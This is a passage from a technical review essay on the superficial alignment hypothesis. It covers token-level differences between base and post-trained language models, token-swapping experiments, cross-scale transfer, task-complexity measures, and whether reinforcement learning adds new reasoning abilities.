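This arithmetic shows that high agreement per token is compatible with completely different replies. It doesn't show that the base model's own reply would be bad, because a good answer doesn't have to match the aligned one word for word. The KL divergence falls at later positions, where the base model has more of the aligned model's text in its context, and that text works like a prompt. The fall is evidence that a base model can continue in an assistant's manner once it has a sample of it, as it did with URIAL's fixed prompt, but not that alignment has little influence on the later parts of a reply, because those parts depend on the opening.

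A token's base rank also doesn't show how much alignment changed its probability. Suppose alignment raises the probability of the base model's top-ranked token from 0.40 to 0.95. The position counts as unshifted, but sampling would produce a different token 60% of the time from the base model and only 5% of the time from the aligned model. Conversely, when many tokens are about equally likely, a token can move from fourth place to first with hardly any change in its probability, and the position counts as shifted.

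*Sparse but Critical* reports such hidden changes. Even where the two distributions differed most, the model trained with reinforcement learning had the same first choice as the base model at about 30% of positions. These changes matter for cross-scale transfer because the formula uses the ratio of probabilities at every position, whatever the base rank, so a small model's alignment shift includes all the changes that the counts leave out.

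Finally, a token classed as stylistic can still affect the content of a reply. "Sorry" may only set the tone in one reply but begin a refusal in another, and "However" can turn agreement into a correction. To find out how much such a token matters, researchers have to change it and see what the model writes next.

### Where reinforcement learning changes a model

Researchers have done this mostly with models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, because the effect of a changed token on a mathematics answer is easy to score. To find the changes, *Sparse but Critical* ran both models on the trained model's solutions and measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their predictions at each position. This measure is a symmetric relative of the KL divergence and cannot exceed about 0.69. The changes were rare, and on average they were largest at the start of a solution,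 where the model chooses an approach. They grew slightly again at the end, where it formats the answer and stops.

The changed positions often held common function words, words for steps in an argument, or pieces of equations. Digits and mathematical operators mostly stayed the same. But lists of frequently changed words can mislead. "The" was among the most common tokens at the changed positions partly because it is a common word, and the two models barely differed in most of the places where it occurred. Some of the words that Lin and colleagues list may also be there partly because they are common.

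Both counts start from text written by the trained model. In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) instead had the base model write the solutions and checked which token the trained model would have ranked highest at each position. They used MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and models trained with two reinforcement learning algorithms, GRPO and PPO.

| Base model | Algorithm | Different first choice, within the base model's top 5 | Different first choice, outside the top 5 | Average base rank of the new choice |
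|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GRPO | 2.09% | 0.02% | 2.30 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GRPO | 1.03% | 0.01% | 2.14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | PPO | 3.96% | 0.12% | 2.39 |
| Qwen3-4B | GRPO | 2.29% | 0.02% | 2.25 |

The changes are therefore rare in the base model's own text too, and the new token is nearly always one that the base model already rated highly. The changes fell mostly where the base model was unsure. Its entropy, a measure of how widely a distribution spreads its probability, was about 8 to 13 times higher at the changed positions than at the others. In the experiments for *Sparse but Critical*, SimpleRL, the more restrictive training recipe, mainly changed uncertain predictions, while DAPO also changed some confident ones.

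Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions changes a model's token predictions far more than reinforcement learning does. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the same 14-billion-parameter base model on the same mathematics problems, using solutions written by a larger model for supervised fine-tuning and only the correct answers for reinforcement learning. The trained model's tokens had moved by an average of 0.98 places from their rank in the base model after reinforcement learning, and by 10.6 places after one version of the fine-tuning. On mathematics problems, the KL divergence from the base model was 0.084 after reinforcement learning and 0.372 after fine-tuning. On a test of following ordinary instructions, which neither training set covered, it was 0.019 after reinforcement learning and 0.283 after fine-tuning.

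In one of their examples, a user asks for an email telling a boss that the user is quitting. The reply from the model trained with reinforcement learning had 14 tokens with a changed rank. The fine-tuned model's reply had 158, including a string of "Wait"s and a "Hmm" more typical of solving puzzles. For a short algebra problem, the counts were 15 and 390. Raw counts exaggerate the contrast if the fine-tuned model also writes longer replies, but the averages differ in the same direction. *The Imitation Game* (2026), which repeats the base-rank procedure after both kinds of training, also describes a much broader change after supervised fine-tuning, with many shifts in formatting and phrasing.

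Supervised fine-tuning does not always have this effect. Vicuna and Mistral's assistant had no other alignment training, and they shifted at only 5 to 7% of positions. How much of a reply changes seems to depend on how much the training text differs from what the base model would have written. Long solutions full of second thoughts probably differ more than ordinary helpful answers do.

Disagreement also does not steadily decline along the reply for models that reason at length. In *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured how often 1.5-billion-parameter models ranked a different token first than the one in a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model's reply. For both the small base model and its instruction-tuned version, the disagreement rate fell to about 0.2 early in the reply, then rose and stayed near 0.3. Between an ordinary instruction-tuned model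 and a base model, the rate fell and stayed low, as in Lin and colleagues' results. Most disagreements with the reasoning model occurred at cues such as "Wait", "maybe" and "Alternatively" at the start of a sentence, and the rate dropped quickly within each sentence.

The reasoning model in these comparisons was also about 20 times larger, so they don't separate the effect of size from that of reasoning training. But a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on similar data, disagreed with the large one much less often throughout, so size alone cannot explain the rebound. Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning is less superficial than instruction following, even though the tokens that differ look just as stylistic.

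### Swapping the changed tokens

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the gain from reinforcement learning depends on these few tokens. On 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, a base model of 4 billion parameters solved 10.0% per attempt, and the same model after reinforcement learning solved 19.3%. They then had the base model write solutions while running the trained model alongside it. Where the two models' most likely next tokens differed, they inserted the trained model's token. Everywhere else they sampled from the base model.

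The trained model supplied about 4% of the tokens, and accuracy rose to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain. With only 120 problems, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 77% to 109%. On MATH-500, where scores are higher, the same method recovered all of the gain for this model and nearly 90% of the gain for two other pairs, with base models of 8 billion and 3 billion parameters.

The few borrowed tokens greatly changed what the base model wrote after them. On AIME, the base model's solutions averaged 3,248 tokens. With the swaps they averaged 6,217, close to the trained model's 6,504, even though the base model still wrote 96% of the text. Each borrowed token becomes part of the context for everything after it, so a few swaps can change the rest of the solution.

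Every solution with swaps began with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word. Zhang and colleagues therefore forced the base model to start with "Alright", with no other help. This single, clearly stylistic word raised accuracy to 13.2%, about 35% of the gain. The later swaps added another 5.2 percentage points, mainly because the trained model's tokens were better and not just because the swaps replaced random sampling with a deterministic choice. When Zhang and colleagues inserted the base model's own most likely token at the same kind of position, accuracy reached only 14.7%. Inserting reflective words such as "Wait" by fixed rules did not reproduce the benefit either.

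*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) found that the opening matters more. In MATH-500 solutions, the KL divergence between base and trained models peaked at the first two tokens, and forcing a suitable opening on the base model recovered most of the accuracy gain. The opening alone did less on the AIME problems, perhaps because they are harder. In either case, the base-rank procedure would count the changed opening as one shifted position out of hundreds or thousands.

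*Sparse but Critical* swapped tokens in both directions at positions where the two distributions differed by more than a set threshold. The table shows the share of tokens changed and the resulting accuracy on AIME problems.

| Problems and recipe | Trained model's tokens inserted into base model's text | Accuracy | Base model's tokens inserted into trained model's text | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
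| 2024, SimpleRL | 3.9% | from 8% to over 25% | 5.0% | from 26% to about 8% |
| 2024, DAPO | 7.8% | from 8% to over 44% | 10.1% | from 45% to about 8% |
| 2025, SimpleRL | 1.5% | from 5% to over 14% | 4.7% | from 13% to under 4% |
| 2025, DAPO | 6.5% | from 5% to over 33% | 9.9% | from 32% to under 4.5% |

For SimpleRL on the 2024 problems, these shares amount to 38 tokens per solution in one direction and 29 in the other. Accuracy changed gradually as the number of swaps grew, so the gain did not depend on a single token. The base model's tokens that ruined the trained model's solutions were mostly sensible, and a human reader would often have considered them equivalent to the tokens they replaced. This seriously weakens any argument that relies on reading the changed tokens to classify them as style or substance.

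Akgül and colleagues report an even cleaner result. When they inserted the trained model's first choice wherever the two models disagreed, accuracy matched the trained model's exactly. But they used greedy decoding throughout, so every token was the trained model's first choice, whether the base model agreed or the researchers inserted it. This reproduces the trained model's own solution, so the accuracy had to match, and the result shows less than it seems to. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by sampling from the base model between the swaps.

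Two other tests by Akgül and colleagues are more informative. In the first, they replaced the base model's token with a random alternative from its top 20. This did not help and often made results worse, so the choice of token matters as well as its position. In the second, they inserted the trained model's tokens only where the base model's entropy was above a fixed threshold. Although this left some disagreements uncorrected, it matched the trained model's accuracy for one 7B pair and came close for the other.

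The swapping experiments are consistent with the hypothesis that a base model can already produce most of what a better solution needs. But if 30 or 40 tokens decide whether a solution is right, transfer is harder, because a small model's alignment shift has to be correct for the large model at those positions. Agreement at the other 95% of positions would not make up for errors there.

### Whether small and large models shift alike

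In all three of Lin and colleagues' pairs, both models have about 7 billion parameters. The results therefore show how far alignment shifts a model of that size, but not whether a model ten times larger shifts in the same places. The similar word lists across pairs are mildly encouraging, because Llama and Mistral had different pretraining and still shifted on many of the same words. But two models that both shift often on "However" may do so in different sentences.

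Similar counts at different sizes do not show that alignment shifts the same positions in both models. If it shifted a small and a large model at 6% of positions each, and the positions were unrelated, only 0.36% of positions would be shifted in both. The counts also depend on more than model size. In Akgül and colleagues' figures, the same 7B base model had almost four times as many changed positions after one group trained it with PPO as after another group trained it with GRPO. That difference is larger than the one between the 1.5B and 7B models trained with GRPO.

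Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024), in *Nudging*, come closer to measuring what transfer requires. They used "alignment" mainly to mean following instructions. For each of three model families, they found the shifted positions between a large base model and its aligned version. The table shows how often the large aligned model's top token at those positions was among a small aligned model's top three, with 200 prompts for each kind of task.

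| Model family | Small and large model | School mathematics | Academic knowledge | Open-ended instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 7B and 70B | 82.6% | 65.4% | 69.7% |
| Gemma 2 | 2B and 27B | 87.6% | 58.2% | 59.6% |
| OLMo | 1B and 7B | 38.0% | 42.7% | 46.9% |

For Llama 2 and Gemma 2, the small aligned model usually rates the right token highly at the positions where the large model's behaviour changes, but it still misses between an eighth and two fifths of them by a lenient standard. For OLMo it misses more than half. The difference in size does not explain OLMo's low figures, because its two models are the closest in size of the three pairs. Perhaps the 1-billion-parameter model is too weak to match the larger one's choices, or the two had less similar alignment training.

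This measure suits the method that Fei and colleagues propose, which inserts words from a small aligned model into a large base model's text wherever the base model's prediction is uncertain. For this method, it is enough that the small aligned model predicts a good word. Cross-scale transfer instead uses the difference between the small aligned model's predictions and the small base model's, and that difference can be wrong even when the small aligned model's prediction is right.

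An example with invented numbers shows how. Suppose the small base model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.50 as the first token of its reply, and alignment raises this to 0.55. The large base model gives "Sure" only 0.04, and aligning it directly would raise this to 0.70. Both aligned models would rank "Sure" first, so this position counts as a success under Fei and colleagues' measure. But the small base model already gave "Sure" a high probability, so alignment multiplies it by only 1.1, while the large model needs a factor of 17.5. If the other tokens all fall in proportion, transferring the small model's shift raises the large model's probability of "Sure" only to about 0.05.

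The measure also covers only positions where alignment shifts the large model, so it misses positions where alignment changes the small model but should not change the large one. Transfer would import those changes too. Li and colleagues' finding that small and large reasoning models rarely disagree has a similar limit, because it compares the models after training and doesn't measure how far each moved from its own base.

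Ouyang and colleagues, who proposed that reinforcement learning changes models of every size in largely the same way, measured how similar those changes were. They gave 50 solutions by a reinforcement-learned 32B model to base and trained models of several sizes. At each position, they subtracted the base model's logits, the raw scores behind its probabilities, from the trained model's, then computed the cosine similarity between the differences for two sizes. The similarity is 1 if training raises and lowers the same tokens in the same proportions in both models, and 0 if the two patterns are unrelated. Averaged over each solution, the similarity was higher for the pairs of sizes where transfer recovered more of the gain from training the large model directly.

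That is the most relevant evidence so far, and it supports the idea that transfer depends on how well the shifts match. But it covers only a handful of size pairs and only mathematics. The average weights every position equally, although the base model already agrees with the trained model at nearly all of them. It also weights every token in the vocabulary equally, including the many thousands that neither model would ever choose. Adding the same number to every logit changes the cosine similarity without changing any probability. Two shifts could therefore be similar on average and still differ at the few positions that determine the answer.

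For ordinary alignment training, no published study seems to have measured whether small and large models of one family shift at the same positions and towards the same tokens. The inference from superficial alignment to transfer assumes that they do. Researchers could test this with a simple experiment. They would run the same replies through four models, a base and an aligned version at each of two sizes, and record each pair's alignment shift at every position. They would then count the positions where only the large pair shifts, where only the small pair shifts, and where both shift but towards different tokens, and compare the overlap with that expected by chance. Four suitable Llama 2 models, at 7 and 70 billion parameters, have been publicly available since 2023.

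## What post-training adds beyond style

The experiments that popularized the superficial alignment hypothesis mostly had judges evaluate conversational replies, and style strongly influences such judgments. On tests with right and wrong answers, accuracy keeps rising well after a model has learned the expected format. Much of today's post-training aims to improve this kind of accuracy. Researchers disagree about whether this training gives a model new abilities or makes it more reliable at things it could already do occasionally.

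### Accuracy keeps rising after the format settles

In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) trained base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families using only supervised fine-tuning. They used 100, 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 examples, except where a dataset was too small for the larger sizes.

| Task | Examples available | Test |
|---|---|---|
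| School mathematics | 7,500 | GSM8K, a set of word problems |
| Multi-step questions | 2,700 | SubQA, where one answer leads to the next |
| Coding | 10,000 | HumanEval+ |
| Following exact instructions | 5,000 or 15,000, from two datasets | IFEval, which checks rules such as "use only lowercase" |

Scores on every task roughly followed a power law, P = a × D^(1/b), where P is the score in percent, D is the number of examples, and a and b are constants fitted to each model and task. Ten times as much data multiplies the score by 10^(1/b). For Llama-3-8B, this factor was about 1.35 on mathematics but only 1.10 on coding. Its fitted coding score rises from 33% at 100 examples to 40% at 10,000, which a defender of the hypothesis could fairly call close to saturation.

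The exact form of the curve deserves little weight because each fit uses only a handful of data sizes, and the mathematics curve for Llama-3-8B would predict impossible scores above 100% beyond about 280,000 examples. But the mathematics scores clearly had not levelled off after a thousand examples, whereas Zhou and colleagues' helpfulness ratings stayed flat as they multiplied their data. To check whether the gains came from test problems leaking into pretraining, Raghavendra and colleagues also used GSM1k, a private set of comparable problems, and found a similar trend.

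They repeated some of the experiments with larger models. The values below come from the fitted curves for school mathematics.

| Base model | Score at 100 examples | Score at 1,000 examples | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 10.5 | 15.2 | 4.8 |
| Llama-2-13B | 20.0 | 27.5 | 7.4 |
| Llama-2-70B | 43.6 | 60.9 | 17.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 34.2 | 47.0 | 12.7 |
| Llama-3-70B | 53.3 | 68.7 | 15.4 |

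The same additional data adds about 5 points to Llama-2-7B's score and 17 to Llama-2-70B's. Relative to its starting score, the smaller model gains slightly more, so most of the difference comes from its lower starting point. Still, to replace the large model's training, the small model's alignment shift would have to raise the large model's score by 17 points, when it raised the small model's by only 5. That could happen if the shift mainly encourages careful working and the large model supplies the mathematics.

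Raghavendra and colleagues compared style with accuracy by fine-tuning one copy of Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 examples of the task itself. GPT-4o then chose the better reply, following the same judging instructions that Zhou and colleagues used.

| Test | Accuracy, LIMA data | Accuracy, task data | Judge preferred LIMA model | Judge preferred task model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
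| School mathematics | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| Multi-step questions | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% |

On the mathematics problems, the judge overwhelmingly preferred the model that got about six out of seven answers wrong. That model's replies read like a chatbot's, while the other model had learned the terse question-and-answer steps of its training data. The judge did prefer the more accurate model on multi-step questions, so such judgements are not always misleading, but a high preference rate is weak evidence that a model can do mathematics.

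Raghavendra and colleagues also had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of error. Most of the improvement in formatting came within the first 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors continued to fall with more data. They conclude that a model does not learn all its capabilities in pretraining, although they allow that it may instead have learned to apply its reasoning effectively. Their accuracy scores can't distinguish between these explanations, because a model that used to solve a problem once in twenty attempts and now solves it every time looks the same on this test as one that couldn't solve it at all before.

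### New facts in multi-step questions

To test the hypothesis's claim about knowledge, Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events that happened after March 2023, when Llama-3-8B's pretraining data ends. They wrote a direct question and a multi-step question about each event. For one event, the direct question was which artist had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify, and the multi-step question was who that artist's father is.

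One experiment compared the base model with a version fine-tuned on older multi-step questions, in a format where the model recalls the relevant event before answering. Each model then received new facts either through further fine-tuning or in its prompt.

| Source of the new facts | Base, direct | Fine-tuned, direct | Base, multi-step | Fine-tuned, multi-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 32% | 12% | 27% |
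| Further fine-tuning | 65% | 81% | 37% | 55% |
| The prompt | 49% | 86% | 34% | 71% |

Raghavendra and colleagues infer that training on multi-step questions helps a model absorb new knowledge and use it. The evidence is stronger that it helps the model use knowledge. After further fine-tuning on the facts, multi-step accuracy rose by 25 points for the base model and 28 points for the model already trained on multi-step questions, a negligible difference with only 100 questions. The second model finished higher mainly because it started higher. But when the facts were in the prompt, it gained 44 points, compared with 22 for the base model.

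Part of that advantage may come from learning to answer questions at all. In a further test, the base model fine-tuned on LIMA's examples scored 48% on multi-step questions with the fact in its prompt, 14 points above the plain base model and 23 below the model with multi-step training. General practice in answering seems to help, but less than practice in multi-step reasoning.

The base model's rise from 8% to 65% on direct questions also shows that fine-tuning can add facts. This is unsurprising because supervised fine-tuning trains the model to predict text, as pretraining does. Zhou and colleagues claimed only that a model's knowledge is learned "almost entirely" during pretraining, so learning about a hundred news events during fine-tuning doesn't contradict them.

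### Task complexity and the shortest program

How much does post-training add, then? Vergara-Browne and colleagues try to express the answer in bits, using their measure of task complexity. A task T is a distribution of inputs together with a rule for scoring outputs. If score(P) is the average score of program P, the complexity of the task at performance δ is:

C(T, δ) = the smallest length(P) for which score(P) ≥ δ

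A program that solved 90% of school mathematics problems without a language model would presumably be very long, because it would have to handle English as well as arithmetic. It can be much shorter if it may call a language model with weights θ. The minimum length is C(T, δ) without the model and the conditional complexity C(T, δ | θ) with it, and the difference is the information that the model contains about the task. The hypothesis is then that many tasks have a high C(T, δ) but a low C(T, δ | θ).

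No procedure can compute these minimum lengths in general, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues look for short programs that work. Any working program gives an upper limit on the complexity. They write the programs in Python, do not count the code of standard libraries, and try three ways of adapting the model:

- The program contains a prompt with instructions or sample answers.
- It contains training examples and fine-tunes the model on them before answering.
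- It contains an adapter, a small set of additional weights that the researchers have already trained.

Arithmetic coding, using the language model's own probabilities, compresses the prompts and training examples. A text to which the model gives probability p takes about log₂(1/p) bits, so text that the model already predicts well adds little to the program's length. Prompts worked best for the shortest programs, training examples for medium lengths, and adapters for the longest.

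The tasks were GSM8K, translation from English to French, and IFEval. Without adaptation, the three pretrained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes), most of it the Python script, raised Olmo3-32B to 72.2%. On translation, a 3,992-bit program raised Olmo3-7B's BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, from 22.63 to 34.43. Instruction following needed larger programs, and all three models reached their best IFEval scores with programs slightly over 1.25 megabytes.

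Vergara-Browne and colleagues then compared checkpoints from different stages of training. With the best program they could find, a randomly initialised Olmo3-7B reached 1.1% on GSM8K, and the pretrained model reached 67.6%. The pretrained model needed a program of about 625 kilobytes to reach that score, and one of about 3.1 megabytes for its best score on IFEval. For the post-trained model, programs longer than about 1.25 kilobytes made hardly any difference. Post-training also raised the best scores. For the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3, they rose from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval.

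The largest program length is probably a loose upper limit on the information the task requires. SmolLM3's pretrained version reached its best GSM8K score only with a program of 50 billion bits, about 6.2 gigabytes. That is roughly the space needed to store all of its weights at 16 bits each, so the program appears to be a complete fine-tuned copy of the model. A program that contained the training data and repeated the fine-tuning could in principle achieve the same score with far fewer bits, since Vergara-Browne and colleagues put the size of the GSM8K data at about 30 million bits, under 4 megabytes.

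The measured effect of post-training may also be somewhat inflated. Vergara-Browne and colleagues point out that both models' post-training data included GSM8K and IFEval training material. They also seem to use "pretrained" for the checkpoint at the end of the first stage of training, before mid-training, so some of the reduction in program length may come from mid-training rather than post-training.

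### What this answer concedes to critics

Task complexity is a reasonable answer to Raghavendra and colleagues, because rising accuracy no longer contradicts the hypothesis if each level of performance has its own program length. A program of a few hundred bytes may be enough for 72% on GSM8K, and a higher score may need a longer one. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that a 151-kilobyte program took Olmo3-32B to 78.4% and that longer programs barely improved on this. They accept that reaching the maximum may take considerably more information.

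Chen and colleagues count knowledge as superficial only if a linear change at the model's output can reproduce it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues similarly see no reason to restrict superficiality to linear changes. Training only the output layer produced programs that were neither short nor accurate, but a model may need only a small amount of information to do a task well even if no adjustment at its last layer can supply that information.

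Vergara-Browne and colleagues' definition sets no limit on how long a program can be before the adaptation stops being superficial, and they say they know of no principled way to choose one. The definition also no longer mentions style or format. A short program may contain a tone of voice, a method for checking sums or a missing fact, and the measure does not distinguish between them. By this definition, if post-training cuts the program length needed for a given score from 5 million bits to 10,000, the post-trained weights contain more information about the task than the pretrained ones did, although the amount added is tiny compared with the trillions of tokens in pretraining.

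Program length also doesn't measure the work of finding the program. In an extreme case, *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train just 13 parameters (26 bytes), which brought a Qwen2.5 model with 8 billion parameters to 91% on GSM8K. Supervised fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger for the same performance. Twenty-six bytes are too few to encode the ability to do arithmetic, so the model must have had almost all of that ability already. But finding those bytes took reinforcement learning, and a user without them would have had a worse model.

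As with counts of shifted tokens, similar program lengths for a small and a large model would not show that the same program works for both.

### Whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has sharpened the same disagreement over whether post-training surfaces existing abilities or adds new ones. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) ask in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* whether a model trained this way can solve problems that its base model could not solve even with many attempts.

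They measure this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled solutions is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, its expected pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k. To reduce noise, they draw more than k samples, count how many of these n samples are correct (c), and calculate the chance that a random choice of k of them would include at least one correct solution.

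Whether training improves a model's score can depend on k, the number of attempts allowed per problem. In an invented example, a base model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 2% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Average pass@1 rises from 6% to 45%, but average pass@256 falls from over 99% to 50%.

Yue and colleagues found this kind of pattern in mathematics, coding and problems that include images. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B, which was trained with the GRPO algorithm on part of Omni-MATH, a set of competition problems. It was tested on a held-out part of Omni-MATH and on MATH-500.

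| Model | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| After 150 training steps | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| After 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| After 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

The base model could already solve nearly all the MATH-500 problems at least once in 256 attempts. Training more than doubled its accuracy on the first attempt but added almost nothing to the range of problems it could solve. On a set of 30 AIME problems, a base model found correct answers to 23, and its trained version found correct answers to 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

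Yue and colleagues say that base models consistently overtake trained ones as k increases, but their own results are less uniform. On MATH-500, models trained with each of the six algorithms they tested had a slightly higher pass@256 than the base model, and on the held-out Omni-MATH problems, three of the six did. These differences are mostly too small to mean much. The safer reading is that a moderate amount of this training barely changed the range of problems the models could solve, and further training narrowed it.

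High pass@k scores could also reflect lucky guesses, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems on GSM8K and 5 of 6 on AIME, excluding an ambiguous case. This is decent evidence against lucky guessing, though one of the two base-model solutions they print as correct is flawed. The problem asks how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain items, and the right answer is 73. The model eventually uses a valid equation, but one total and a number it subtracts are both 100 too small, so the errors cancel and it arrives at 73.

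In another test, Yue and colleagues used perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts a text, averaged over its tokens. The base model predicted solutions from its trained version about as well as the more typical of its own. However, the test covered only two problems, and an average over thousands of tokens can hide a few improbable ones. Since swapping a few per cent of tokens can decide whether a solution is right, low perplexity doesn't guarantee that the base model would often get the decisive steps right.

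### Replies from 2026

The usual training method may be partly responsible for the narrowing. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the narrowing to problems that the base model rarely solves. Correct solutions to these problems do not reliably appear in the small groups of samples used for training, so the model loses them. The paper also reports that a modified method that preserves these solutions improved both first-attempt accuracy and the number of problems solved with many attempts.

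Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why ordinary training gets stuck. In GRPO, the model samples a group of solutions to each problem, and a checker gives each a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training then raises the probability of a solution in proportion to its advantage:

advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the standard deviation of the group's rewards

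A tiny constant in the denominator avoids division by zero. If every solution in the group is wrong, all the rewards equal the average, so every advantage is zero. Ordinary reinforcement learning therefore gets no signal from problems the model cannot solve.

Cai and colleagues get around this by using a teacher's solutions. Before each of three rounds of training, they find problems at the edge of what the model can solve in 256 attempts and fine-tune it on teacher-written solutions to about 20 of them. Averaged over five starting models and three mathematics tests, pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. They also cite earlier work in which longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning widened the range of problems models could solve without such a curriculum.

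The result supports some of the claims called superficial alignment but not others. The process needed little data, since a few dozen examples were enough to start it, but the model ended up solving problems it had not solved before in hundreds of attempts. The result doesn't show that reinforcement learning alone creates abilities, because the new solutions came from a teacher. At least three of the five starting models had already gone through post-training, so the comparison is not always with what is strictly a base model.

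Both sides' conclusions depend on how many attempts they allow. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has only a 23% chance of solving it within 256. If training raises its success rate to 2%, that chance rises to over 99%, and the problem appears to have moved from outside the model's abilities to inside them. One can call this a new ability or a twentyfold gain in reliability. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would spell out a solution given an astronomically large number of attempts, and they defend their limits as realistic amounts of computing. As with program length, the underlying quantity is continuous. Choosing the right one of 256 samples takes 8 bits of information, and choosing the right one of a million takes about 20.

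The evidence so far favours the view that standard reinforcement learning mostly makes existing abilities reliable. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) describes recent studies as supporting this view, and adds that the training works less well on Llama models than on Qwen models. If reinforcement learning depends so much on pretraining, the many results on Qwen2.5 may not hold for other model families.

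Even if training only sharpens what a base model can already do, the zero-advantage problem means that it sharpens different abilities in different models, which complicates the case for transfer. Suppose, with invented rates, that a small model solves a problem 1% of the time and a large one 30% of the time. With groups of eight samples, the small model has at least one correct solution in about 8% of groups and the large model in about 94%. The large model would therefore learn from this problem nearly every time it came up, while the small model would rarely learn from it. Transfer could still work if the small model learns general habits, such as checking a result, from easier problems and the large model can use them on harder ones.

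### Eight hundred worked solutions

Distillation, here meaning supervised fine-tuning on another model's reasoning, can apparently do more than sharpen abilities the base model already has. Yue and colleagues examined a 7B model that its developers had trained on long solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model. It solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts per problem they tested. They conclude that distillation can introduce reasoning patterns that the base model lacked.

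In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same kind of training. The paper's name and argument follow LIMA. They argue that a small number of well-chosen demonstrations should be enough to bring out complex reasoning if pretraining has supplied the relevant knowledge. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 800 mathematics problems with long solutions and compared it with the same model trained on much larger datasets.

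| Training data | Examples | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 16.5% | 79.4% | 49.9% |
| NuminaMath | 100,000 | 6.5% | 59.2% | 32.3% |
| OpenThoughts | 114,000 | 50.2% | 80.6% | 58.3% |
| LIMO | 800 | 63.3% | 95.6% | 78.1% |

The gains extended to subjects outside the training data. On GPQA, a test of science questions, accuracy rose from 48.0% to 70.7%. Training instead on 100,000 unsuitable examples from NuminaMath left the model worse than before.

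Ye and colleagues started with tens of millions of problems and kept those that a strong reasoning model solved in only one to three of 32 attempts. They then took solutions from DeepSeek-R1 and two other reasoning models and ranked them by a formula that selects for style. Length counted for 30% of the score, words such as "check" and "verify" for 20%, tentative words such as "perhaps" for 25%, and connectives such as "therefore" for 25%. Doubting and checking one's work is a way of writing, but it is also a way of getting the right answer. If imitating that style raises accuracy on a hard competition from 16.5% to 63.3%, then style and ability are not separate enough for the usual statement of the hypothesis to make sense.

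LIMO is strong evidence that a small amount of data can be enough, but weaker evidence that pretraining had supplied the ability. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had already had extensive post-training, and the 800 solutions came from models that owe much of their skill to reinforcement learning, so the small dataset passes on the results of a large effort made elsewhere. Comparing pass@k at large k before and after fine-tuning would help show whether the training brought out solutions the starting model could already find, but Ye and colleagues measured only first-attempt accuracy.

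### Post-training since 2023

LIMA's alignment data came to about 750,000 tokens. Vergara-Browne and colleagues give the amounts that developers have reported for two recent open models.

| Model | Pretraining tokens | Mid-training tokens | Post-training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 8 trillion | 3.2 trillion | 37.5 billion |
| Olmo3-7B | 5.93 trillion | 150 billion | 45 billion |

The post-training of these fairly small models used 50,000 to 60,000 times as many tokens as LIMA, but still less than 1% as many as their pretraining. These figures are compatible with the view that most knowledge comes from pretraining, and they don't show how much of the post-training data was necessary. But post-training on tens of billions of tokens could teach a model much more than style.

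The content of post-training has also changed. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards the dominant approach to post-training reasoning models, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that it is frequently used. The Llama 2 results are still useful evidence about where factual knowledge comes from and about the tone and layout of conversational replies, but they cannot show whether training on long chains of reasoning is superficial.

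Mid-training, the stage between pretraining and post-training, makes the hypothesis harder to test on newer models. For SmolLM3, it used about 85 times as many tokens as post-training. If developers teach reasoning during mid-training, post-training will look superficial because the model will already reason well. Whether the hypothesis holds then depends partly on which checkpoint counts as the base model.

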